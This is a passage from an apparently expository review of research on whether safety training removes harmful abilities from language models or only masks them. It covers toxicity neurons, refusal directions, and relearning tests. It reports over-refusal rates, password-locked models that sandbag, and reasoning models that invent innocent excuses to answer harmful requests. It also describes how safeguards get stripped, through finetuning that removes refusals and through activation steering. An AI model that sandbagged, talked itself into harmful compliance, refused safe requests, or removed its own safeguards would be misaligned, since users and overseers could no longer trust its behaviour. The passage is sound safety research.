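A stronger test is to give finetuning an ideal target, a model that never learned the ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then finetuned the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

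The team also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model had been trained to copy the same outputs, so the difference in learning speed must come from what was left in its weights. An arithmetic experiment, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division, gave the same result. HH finetuning aims for much less, since it only rewards better answers, so there is little reason to expect it to remove more.

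Facts can seem to disappear in a similar way. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then on further tasks. Because the researchers know every fact a model has learned, they can distinguish lost knowledge from lost "task alignment", the learned connection between a type of question and the knowledge needed to answer it.

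Refusal can be more closely mixed with the ability it blocks than the word "wrapper" suggests. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, taught two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, then to refuse one of these tasks. Refusal used the same parts of the network that had carried out the tasks. In models that were trained on both tasks equally from the start, the two tasks shared those parts, and learning to refuse one task made the model refuse the other too. Models that had mostly learned one task before the other used more separate parts for the two tasks and over-refused much less.

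In a second experiment, the team trained models on short profiles that sometimes broke rules such as "Bob must be a builder", then finetuned them only on profiles that followed the rules. The finetuned models almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. But when the researchers wrote the beginning of a profile and measured the probabilities for the word that a rule determined, some models still gave forbidden answers a noticeable probability.

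There is also some evidence that abilities don't always survive further training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that a model with 11.5 million weights could lose a grammatical rule when it continued ordinary text-prediction training on a different mix of text. The change wasn't visible in the overall training loss. This shows that a model can stop using an ability that nobody was trying to suppress, but it doesn't prove that the ability was removed, because the model might still relearn the rule quickly.

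### From small models to frontier training

These experiments show that finetuning can hide an ability almost completely without removing it. They are less useful for predicting how often this happens in a large assistant, partly because the original HH recipe used reinforcement learning against a preference model and none of the safety experiments did. The closest was the 2024 comparison, which included direct preference optimisation.

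Jain and colleagues also limit their claims to finetuning at learning rates often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in the original training. Developers commonly finetune this way, but many small steps of reinforcement learning can add up to a large change. On the other hand, the counting models went through 10,000 finetuning steps after at most 200,000 steps of initial training, which is probably a larger share than harmlessness training takes up in a frontier model.

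Larger models probably keep their abilities better through finetuning. Bai and colleagues found that finetuning lowered the test scores of small models but not large ones, so if an ability survives in a model with 3 million weights, a similar ability should be at least as likely to survive in a much larger model. Researchers can check this directly by studying the internals of natural-language models and by running retraining tests at full size.

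The narrowness of the tasks is harder to allow for. Counting letters takes one short calculation, while a dangerous project might take many steps that must all succeed. If finetuning lowered a model's accuracy from 99% to 95% on each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten would fall from about 90% to 60%. Testing any single step with a linear readout or quick retraining would suggest that the ability was nearly intact, even though the model was much less reliable at the whole task.

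## Looking inside trained language models

Nobody knows in advance everything a full-size language model has learned. But many developers publish their models' weights, so researchers can compare a model before and after finetuning and see which weights changed.

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, change with every word. GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 355 million weights, keeps a list of 1,024 activations for each token and updates the list at each of its 24 layers.

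One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Some of the directions in which the arrow can point correspond to concepts. For example, the further the activations extend in a "rudeness" direction, the ruder the text tends to be. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

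### How GPT-2 became less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make GPT-2 medium write fewer insults and obscenities, then looked for what had changed inside the model.

They first had to find out where the toxic language came from. Using about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes GPT-2's activations as input. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, so the activations contain information about toxicity. This doesn't prove that GPT-2 uses the information when it generates text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers must be careful when drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

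Lee and colleagues therefore looked for weights that produce toxic words. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has a part called the MLP, with 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two lists of weights, a key and a value. The neuron compares the current activations with its key and adds its value to them in proportion to the match:

amount added = σ(x · k) × v

Here x is the list of activations, k the key and v the value. The product x · k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero, so a neuron whose key doesn't match x adds almost nothing.

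The team picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of them made swearwords or insults such as "idiots" more likely. To test whether these vectors affect what GPT-2 writes, the researchers subtracted one of them from the last layer's activations while the model answered 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

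For the preference training, they made 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences, with one ordinary and one toxic continuation in each pair, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the ordinary one. Training stopped improving the model after about 6,000 pairs. By then, toxicity had fallen to 0.208, and the model had become only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

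Finetuning had hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the vectors that promote toxic words were unchanged, but finetuning had changed how strongly the model activated them. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a toxic neuron's key is (1, −2) and the activations are (3, 1). The match is 3 − 2 = 1, so the neuron adds its value. If finetuning shifts the activations to (2.5, 1.5), the match is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and the neuron adds almost nothing, though its weights are the same.

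Lee and colleagues traced this shift to many neurons in earlier layers, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative activation. Finetuning had moved these neurons' values slightly in the direction opposite to the shift, and multiplying them by the negative activations reversed each change. Each neuron contributed very little, but together they moved the activations far enough to leave the toxic neurons mostly inactive.

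The old tendency is still visible in the model's predictions. Before finetuning, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity. Afterwards it wrote "work", but the obscenity was still its third most likely next word.

High cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence that an ability had survived finetuning. Changes this small cut toxicity by more than half, and equally small ones might damage the model's knowledge of a fact. Better evidence is that the particular vectors that promote toxic words were intact and the model had stopped triggering them. But swearing is a much simpler ability than chemical reasoning, so an intact vector for insults doesn't show whether a long chain of such reasoning would survive.

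The pattern differs from the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found in small models, where finetuning made more localised changes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may explain the difference, because it discourages large changes and so favours many small ones. If they are right, the changes in the original HH models may be less scattered, since Bai and colleagues used a penalty too small to have much effect.

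### How much the toxic neurons explain

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-wrote, disputes part of this account. The researchers repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then returned to each model as it was before DPO and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If quieting those neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this change should have reproduced most of it.

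| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop explained by the 256 most toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

GPT-2's starting score is higher than in the earlier study because the team used a different toxicity scorer.

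The rest of the drop came from small shifts in neurons throughout the MLPs. Neurons that promote toxic language became slightly less active, and neurons that suppress it became slightly more active. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted in a direction that reduced toxicity and the others shifted in a direction that increased it, for a net reduction. When the researchers copied over only the helpful shifts, toxicity fell about as much as it had with DPO, and it fell further in two models.

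The two studies disagree about how training reduced toxicity, but Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' values before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99. They conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked", but they inferred this from how the training works and didn't measure how much retraining would bring the toxicity back.

In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1% while the model was writing. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it had with DPO, though the quality of the text also fell somewhat. The models still had everything they had stored, so a reduction of this size doesn't require removing anything.

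Both studies measure toxicity along a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used several directions for GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another. Hate speech and obscenity may well have separate mechanisms that a single score mixes.

### Facts before and after finetuning

Toxic language is mostly a matter of word choice, so evidence about knowledge has to come from other studies. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares where base and finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B store simple facts.

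Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times. In the first run, the model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its activations. In the second, it reads a false one that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". In the third, it reads the false statement again, but the researchers replace the activations at one layer and one token with those from the true statement. They then compute

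score = log(probability of "TRUE" / probability of "FALSE")

If the replacement raises the model's probability of "TRUE" from 10% to 80%, the score rises from −2.2 to 1.4, and that location evidently carries information about the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where that information is.

The maps for Llama's base and fully finetuned versions had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements, including one drawn from finetuning data. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity, because the team first set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which makes the maps agree wherever neither shows anything important. The maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 at individual locations, but the important locations were nearly the same in both.

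The team also copied activations from one version into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the finetuned model, but those from the finetuned model often failed in the base model. So the finetuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts, and it has also developed new ones. This is better evidence than the maps because it shows that the model can act on the old representations.

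However, the facts concerned cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish vocabulary, which no safety training discourages a model from discussing. These results don't show whether knowledge of pathogens survives equally well, though finetuning doesn't reward the model for forgetting that either.

Du and colleagues then compared the base and finetuned models' directions for truth and refusal. To find the truth direction, they averaged a model's activations over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones. This direction was very similar in the base and finetuned models. They found the refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. This followed work by Arditi and colleagues, who had found that one such direction strongly affects whether a model refuses. The refusal direction differed between the base and finetuned models.

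The refusal direction from a finetuned model also had its expected effect in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the finetuned one. So base models already contain mechanisms that can produce a refusal. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a base model will usually complete a refusal when given its opening words.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In a safety-trained model, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent harmfulness, refusal, or both, because the model refuses most of the harmful ones.

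In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and tested the effect of adding each to a model's activations. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's assessment of whether the instruction was harmful.

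To tell these effects apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request was harmful and had it reply "Certainly" or "No". "Certainly" usually begins a helpful answer, but here it meant that the request was harmful. A model that had only become more inclined to refuse would tend toward "No", while one that classified the request as harmful would say "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it, which could explain some over-refusal. For instance, after Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on the full HH data, it refused many safe prompts that mentioned particular ethnic groups. The model may have learned from this data to refuse prompts containing certain words, without classing those prompts as harmful. If so, developers could reduce over-refusal without making the model better at recognising harm.

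A later paper, *HARC* (2026), also reports that aligned models represent harmfulness and refusal along separable directions. It introduces a finetuning method that couples the two, both while the model reads a request and while it writes the answer. The method improved safety without reducing general ability. This improvement suggests that standard training links recognising harm only loosely to refusing harmful requests.

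If refusal is a response the model adds after assessing a request, the model could refuse without losing any of the requested knowledge, but these experiments did not look for that knowledge.

### Three ways of training a model to refuse

Much of this research examines finished models from different developers, so it is hard to tell which features come from the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026). They finetuned three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, with three methods each.

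The first method trained the model to imitate good answers. The second trained it to imitate answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without comparing the model to a frozen copy of itself. The training data for both kinds of imitation contained 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety-related ones. ORPO needs a rejected answer for each prompt, so its data only partly matched the data for the other two methods and contained 11,179 prompts.

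The team measured harmful compliance on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised. It measured over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
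| Llama, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
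| Qwen, imitation with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The most striking case is Gemma trained with ORPO, which complied with none of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 72.1% for the base model, but refused nearly a third of safe prompts, where the base model had refused almost none. Gemma trained with reasoning refused only 0.8% of safe prompts and complied with 7.9% of StrongREJECT requests, but it did much worse than ORPO on WildJailbreak.

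Refusing more safe prompts did not reliably make the models safer. In all three models, plain imitation led to more harmful compliance and more over-refusal than ORPO did, although the difference in over-refusal for Gemma was within the margin of error.

In each model, the three methods produced refusal directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. The directions from plain imitation and ORPO were always more like each other than like the one from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal from plain imitation and ORPO peaked in the middle or later layers and then weakened, while the signal from reasoning rose gradually.

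Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the components that cause refusals by copying activations between runs on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The results depended on both the base model and the training method. In Llama trained by plain imitation, the largest effect came from a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, an MLP near the end of the network mattered most, and after ORPO the effects were spread over many MLPs. In Gemma, plain imitation and ORPO spread the effects almost evenly over all the important components. In Qwen, MLPs dominated with every method.

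Some of these details are unreliable. When the team resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in two of the Gemma models changed considerably. Between two runs on the same hardware, the same model also switched from refusing to complying on 18 of the 256 harmless prompts. The broad differences between reasoning and the other methods appear in all three base models, so they are more reliable than any claim about a single component.

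Another experiment tested whether refusal is separate from general ability. The researchers gave the models 200 exam questions while pushing their activations toward refusal with increasing strength. Gemma's scores hardly changed, but the score of the Llama model trained by plain imitation fell from 35.5% to 16.5% and then to 0%. The researchers conclude that safety and general ability overlap in Llama's representations but are largely independent in Gemma's.

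The exam is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scored 0% must have stopped giving usable answers, either because it refused or because its text broke down. The push interfered with answering, but the facts were presumably still in the weights, which nobody had changed.

Nguyen and colleagues list three properties they would want from safety training: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that developers can strengthen without loss of ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three. The models have only 8 or 9 billion weights, and the comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, which the original HH recipe relied on. Since changing the method changed the mechanism so much even with the same base model, there is no good reason to assume refusal in a current Claude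 or GPT model works like refusal in any of these nine models.

### Which weights carry refusal

Activations show where a refusal signal appears during a run. To find the weights responsible, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, transferred weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted the resulting refusals. They used two pairs of models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights per model.

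The largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The researchers selected 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe-R1-7B refused but the original model answered. Because of this selection, moving all the safety-trained weights into the original model would make it refuse all 200 prompts.

| Weights moved into the original model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
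|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 only | 13 | 1 |

Refusal depends far more on the MLPs than on attention. When the team added MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful group to add first in both pairs.

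However, the effects of the separate parts don't add up to the full effect. Moving the attention and MLP weights separately produced 69 refusals in total, so at least some of the remaining 31 depend on both kinds of weights changing together. Adding more safety-trained weights also sometimes made the model refuse less. It refused 64 harmful prompts with six of the seven groups of MLP layers in place, and 61 with all seven. These results would be unlikely if refusal came from a self-contained filter.

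Researchers also believe that MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Safety training therefore seems to make its most important changes in the same kind of component, and could damage some of that knowledge. Zong and colleagues counted only refusals, so their results can't show whether it did. They also chose prompts on which the two models disagreed, and the pattern may be less clear on ordinary requests.

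### Can safety be separated from general learning?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for a subspace, meaning a small set of directions in the weights, specific to refusal. They did not find one. Developers could have protected such a subspace during later training and left the rest of the model free to learn.

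Researchers looking for a safety subspace subtracted each base model's weights from those of its finetuned version. They ranked the directions of the difference by their share of the total change and took the leading ones as the candidate subspace. They then trained the finetuned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along the candidate directions. This part improved mathematics more than an equally large change along random directions did, and it also increased harmfulness more. Any change along the candidate directions therefore seems to have a large effect, whether good or bad.

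In another test, the researchers trained a model on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the candidate directions. This reduced both harmfulness and the gain in mathematics, so the removal was not specific to harmfulness.

To check whether some other set of directions might still be specific to safety, the team measured how much the leading directions of different weight changes overlapped, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If there were a safety subspace, safety training and harmful training should overlap strongly, because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. Instead, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. When the team used models trained only on safe answers, the greatest overlap was between that safety training and mathematics training. The results were the same when the team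 used DPO for the safety training.

This contrasts with the artificial-language experiments of Jain and colleagues, in which the weight changes from safety training had almost no effect on safe inputs. The training data may explain part of the difference. Jain and colleagues' small models could already do every task before safety training, while Ponkshe and colleagues started from base models, which were also learning from the safe answers how to respond to a question. Some of what Ponkshe and colleagues call a safety update is probably ordinary instruction-following, which would likely overlap with mathematics training.

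They found no separate region in the activations either. Activations for harmful prompts from two collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. This is compatible with the work on refusal and harmfulness directions, because the two approaches measure different things. Suppose that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts vary along the same 99 directions and differ consistently only along one more. An overlap measure would rate the two sets as at least 99% alike, but a probe that used the remaining direction could separate them every time.

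The same training can also look different in a model's weights than in its activations. In GPT-2, thousands of tiny weight changes, spread over many layers, combined to produce one consistent shift in the activations. Refusal might likewise be easy to find in a model's activations but not be confined to a separate set of weights. If so, a developer could monitor or strengthen the refusal signal but could not remove safety training from the model as a unit.

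Ulurmak and Kurban warn against generalising too far from the localisation studies. Finding components that control refusal in one model supports the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but it does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Those components also may not matter in another model. Refusal is probably the easiest part of harmlessness to locate, because a model either refuses or doesn't. A model trained with safe-completions has to choose what to leave out at many points in a long answer, and none of these studies examined how it does this.

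## What further training brings back

Researchers can measure how much training it takes to restore the ability behind a refusal by training the finetuned model a little more and testing it again. Inspecting the model's internals can reveal how it refuses, but not how much training that would take. If a small amount of general or unrelated training brings an ability back, that training can't have supplied it, so finetuning had only suppressed the ability. The small models that regained their skill at counting letters are an example.

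### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Further training can also teach a model something new. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finetuned model's test score rises from 30% to 70% after more training. If the same training raises the score of a model that never had the ability from 30% to 65%, the training taught most of what the test measures. If that model only reaches 32%, nearly all of the finetuned model's gain came from what it already knew.

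Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, criticise earlier relearning tests for lacking a reliable baseline. In their own test, they take a set of facts that a model is supposed to have lost, split it at random, retrain the model on one part and test it on the other. The facts must be independent, as the dates of unrelated historical events mostly are, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the rest. If the untaught facts come back, they were already in the weights, provided that the same retraining gives no such gain to a model that never learned any of the facts.

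Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal:

mutual information between the final weights and the answer = 0

A model has truly lost a fact if there is no mutual information between the fact and the model's weights, meaning that the weights contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact would have weights that were not predictably different. The unlearning methods tested mostly failed by this standard, because retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts from pretraining.

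Researchers use a similar control for image generators. *UNO* (2025) retrains a model that has unlearned a class of images and compares it with an "oracle" model that was never trained on them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured how large the confound can be. They used models that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew how much ability was hidden. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance every time. But it also raised the scores of two models with no hidden ability by 10 percentage points, each on one test. One of them gained the same 10 points on a set of reasoning problems after training on a coding example, so even unrelated training can raise a score when no ability has been suppressed.

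The gain from further training can also be larger than the ability that was hidden. One model scored 13 points higher with its password but about 35 points higher after training. At tic-tac-toe, most models became almost unbeatable because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

### The safety gap

One way around the confound is to measure knowledge before any further training. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this at FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety. They define

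effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, though most are harmless themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance with the safeguards removed, minus the same product with them in place.

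Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.70 and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.035. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the figure rises by 0.63 to 0.665 (0.70 × 0.95), even though the model has learned nothing new.

The team measured Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% with safeguards and as high as 95% without them. The gap therefore grew with model size. The table shows why by applying the same illustrative compliance rates to every model.

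| Accuracy | With safeguards (5% compliance) | Without safeguards (95% compliance) | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| 70% | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.630 |
| 85% | 0.043 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

With safeguards in place, the models look about equally safe at every size, so the larger models' greater knowledge hardly shows. Raw accuracy also understates the difference. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. Corrected for guessing, the smallest model's score falls from 55% to about 40% and the largest model's from 85% to about 80%, which means the largest has roughly twice the knowledge of the smallest.

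The researchers measured accuracy by taking the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would otherwise have refused to answer. This let them show that the released models already had the knowledge before any retraining that might have taught it, which is strong evidence that the safety training had left the tested knowledge in place.

The product may overstate the risk, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless substitutes. Multiple-choice scores also missed some damage. When the team removed the safeguards by finetuning, the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Quality hardly changed when they removed refusals without any training, so the loss came from the finetuning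 and not from the absence of refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer about to publish a model's weights also has to consider abilities that other people could add. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, in which the researchers simulated a skilled attacker with a large computing budget.

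Further reinforcement learning reduced one version's refusals of unsafe prompts to close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks. Other versions also received specialist training, one in biology and web research and another in cybersecurity. Because this training could add new skills as well as remove refusals, these versions' scores are better evidence of what an attacker could build than of what the original safety training had suppressed.

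The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the biology version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The biology version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a web browser.

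Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. The released model had never refused these tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The contrast with biology suggests that most of the large jump there came from abilities the model already had but refusals had blocked, with help from better access to information. But the two fields differ in too many ways for this contrast to replace a proper comparison model.

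On OpenAI's own biology tests, the specialist version scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training did not bring the model to the High risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This result contributed to the decision to release the weights.

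Wallace and colleagues warn that they may not have reached the model's limit, because their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple. The reassuring result also depends on how capable gpt-oss was to begin with. OpenAI has since given GPT-6.2 Astra much higher risk ratings, so removing that model's refusals would expose far more harmful capability.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

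Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. Companies often train a finished model further on their own material, such as customer questions or computer code. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount of entirely harmless training could raise the share of harmful answers from almost none to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after training on a harmless task, though less than after training on harmful examples.

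A simple explanation is that harmless training data usually contains only helpful answers, so training on it amounts to more helpfulness training, which on its own makes models easier to misuse. Other researchers have attributed the loss of safety to a few unusual examples whose training signals conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing harmless examples with high conflict, with low conflict, or at random, and all three sets did comparable damage. Conflicting examples may therefore make the damage worse, but they aren't necessary to cause it.

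To see what had happened to the refusals, the team converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. They then calculated

margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

Guo and colleagues found that after harmless training, a model's refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but its compliance score rose earlier and went higher. To use invented scores, refusal might lead by 8 to 5 before the training and trail by 7 to 9 afterwards, so the model now complies although the signal for refusal has hardly weakened. Guo and colleagues also copied activations between the two versions of the model and found that the final layers determined whether it refused or complied.

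They also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. If g is the list of numbers showing how each weight affects the log-probability of a refusal, then

sharpness = the largest average of (g · v)² over all directions v of length 1

A high value means that a small step in some direction would greatly change the probability of refusing. After the harmless training, sharpness in part of the last layer had risen 11.2 times for refusals and only 1.2 times for science answers. Guo and colleagues argue that this explains why refusals break so easily while knowledge survives. But sharpness may have risen partly because the model had already stopped refusing, since g tends to be larger for answers that a model considers unlikely. This would not explain why the rise was confined to the final layers.

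A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without changing any weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representations of safety were still intact. The opening's effect is weak evidence for this, since such openings also make base models refuse. Recovery from a few examples is better evidence, but like any relearning test, it needs a control model that never had safety training and is given the same examples.

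### How reasoning training masks safety behaviour

Many developers now train models, mostly on mathematics and code, to write out long chains of reasoning. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared models from several families before and after this kind of training. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a set of harmful prompts, and the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%. Yet when asked whether the same prompts were safe, the reasoning versions classed 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

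In a substantial share of the harmful answers, the model's written reasoning included an innocent excuse that the user never gave. For example, when a user asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, the reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly identified the request as harmful.

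Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in ordinary models, and Yong and Bach later applied a similar analysis to one reasoning model. Its activations pointed much further toward compliance than the original model's did. As it wrote its excuses, its activations also moved away from the direction for perceived harmfulness. Pushing them back along that direction restored refusals, so the excuses seem to affect the model's decision to comply rather than only justify it afterward. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training raised refusals above 95% while keeping the gains in reasoning.

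In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tested whether two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 still had their safety behaviour. Adding a safety prompt to the 8-billion-parameter model reduced harmful answers from 29% to 1% on one set of requests and from 33% to 17% on another. But its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%.

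This trade-off suggested that active reasoning might be suppressing the safety behaviour. To test this, the team deleted neurons that mattered for reasoning problems but not for a set of safety examples. Harmful answers became clearly less common, while deleting a random 20% of neurons made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

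There are two other possible explanations. The pruning method was designed to keep the neurons most important for the safety examples, which would favour refusal. A model that has lost much of its reasoning may also be less able to write a harmful answer. This second explanation became less likely when the team retrained a few layers of the unpruned models to match the pruned models' activations on harmful prompts. The retraining included no sample refusals, yet four reasoning models became much safer and kept their reasoning performance.

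The source of the recovered behaviour is less clear. Li and colleagues note that these DeepSeek models were not built on safety-trained ones. Some of the recovered behaviour may therefore be a tendency to refuse that base models learn from ordinary text, rather than a remnant of earlier safety training.

### When damaged competence looks like a change in safety

A model that can no longer write a sensible answer is hard to score for safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) finetuned four small chat models on harmless tasks, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions and used an automatic judge to decide which answers were harmful.

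| Model | Harmful answers before finetuning | After training on mathematics | After training on multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

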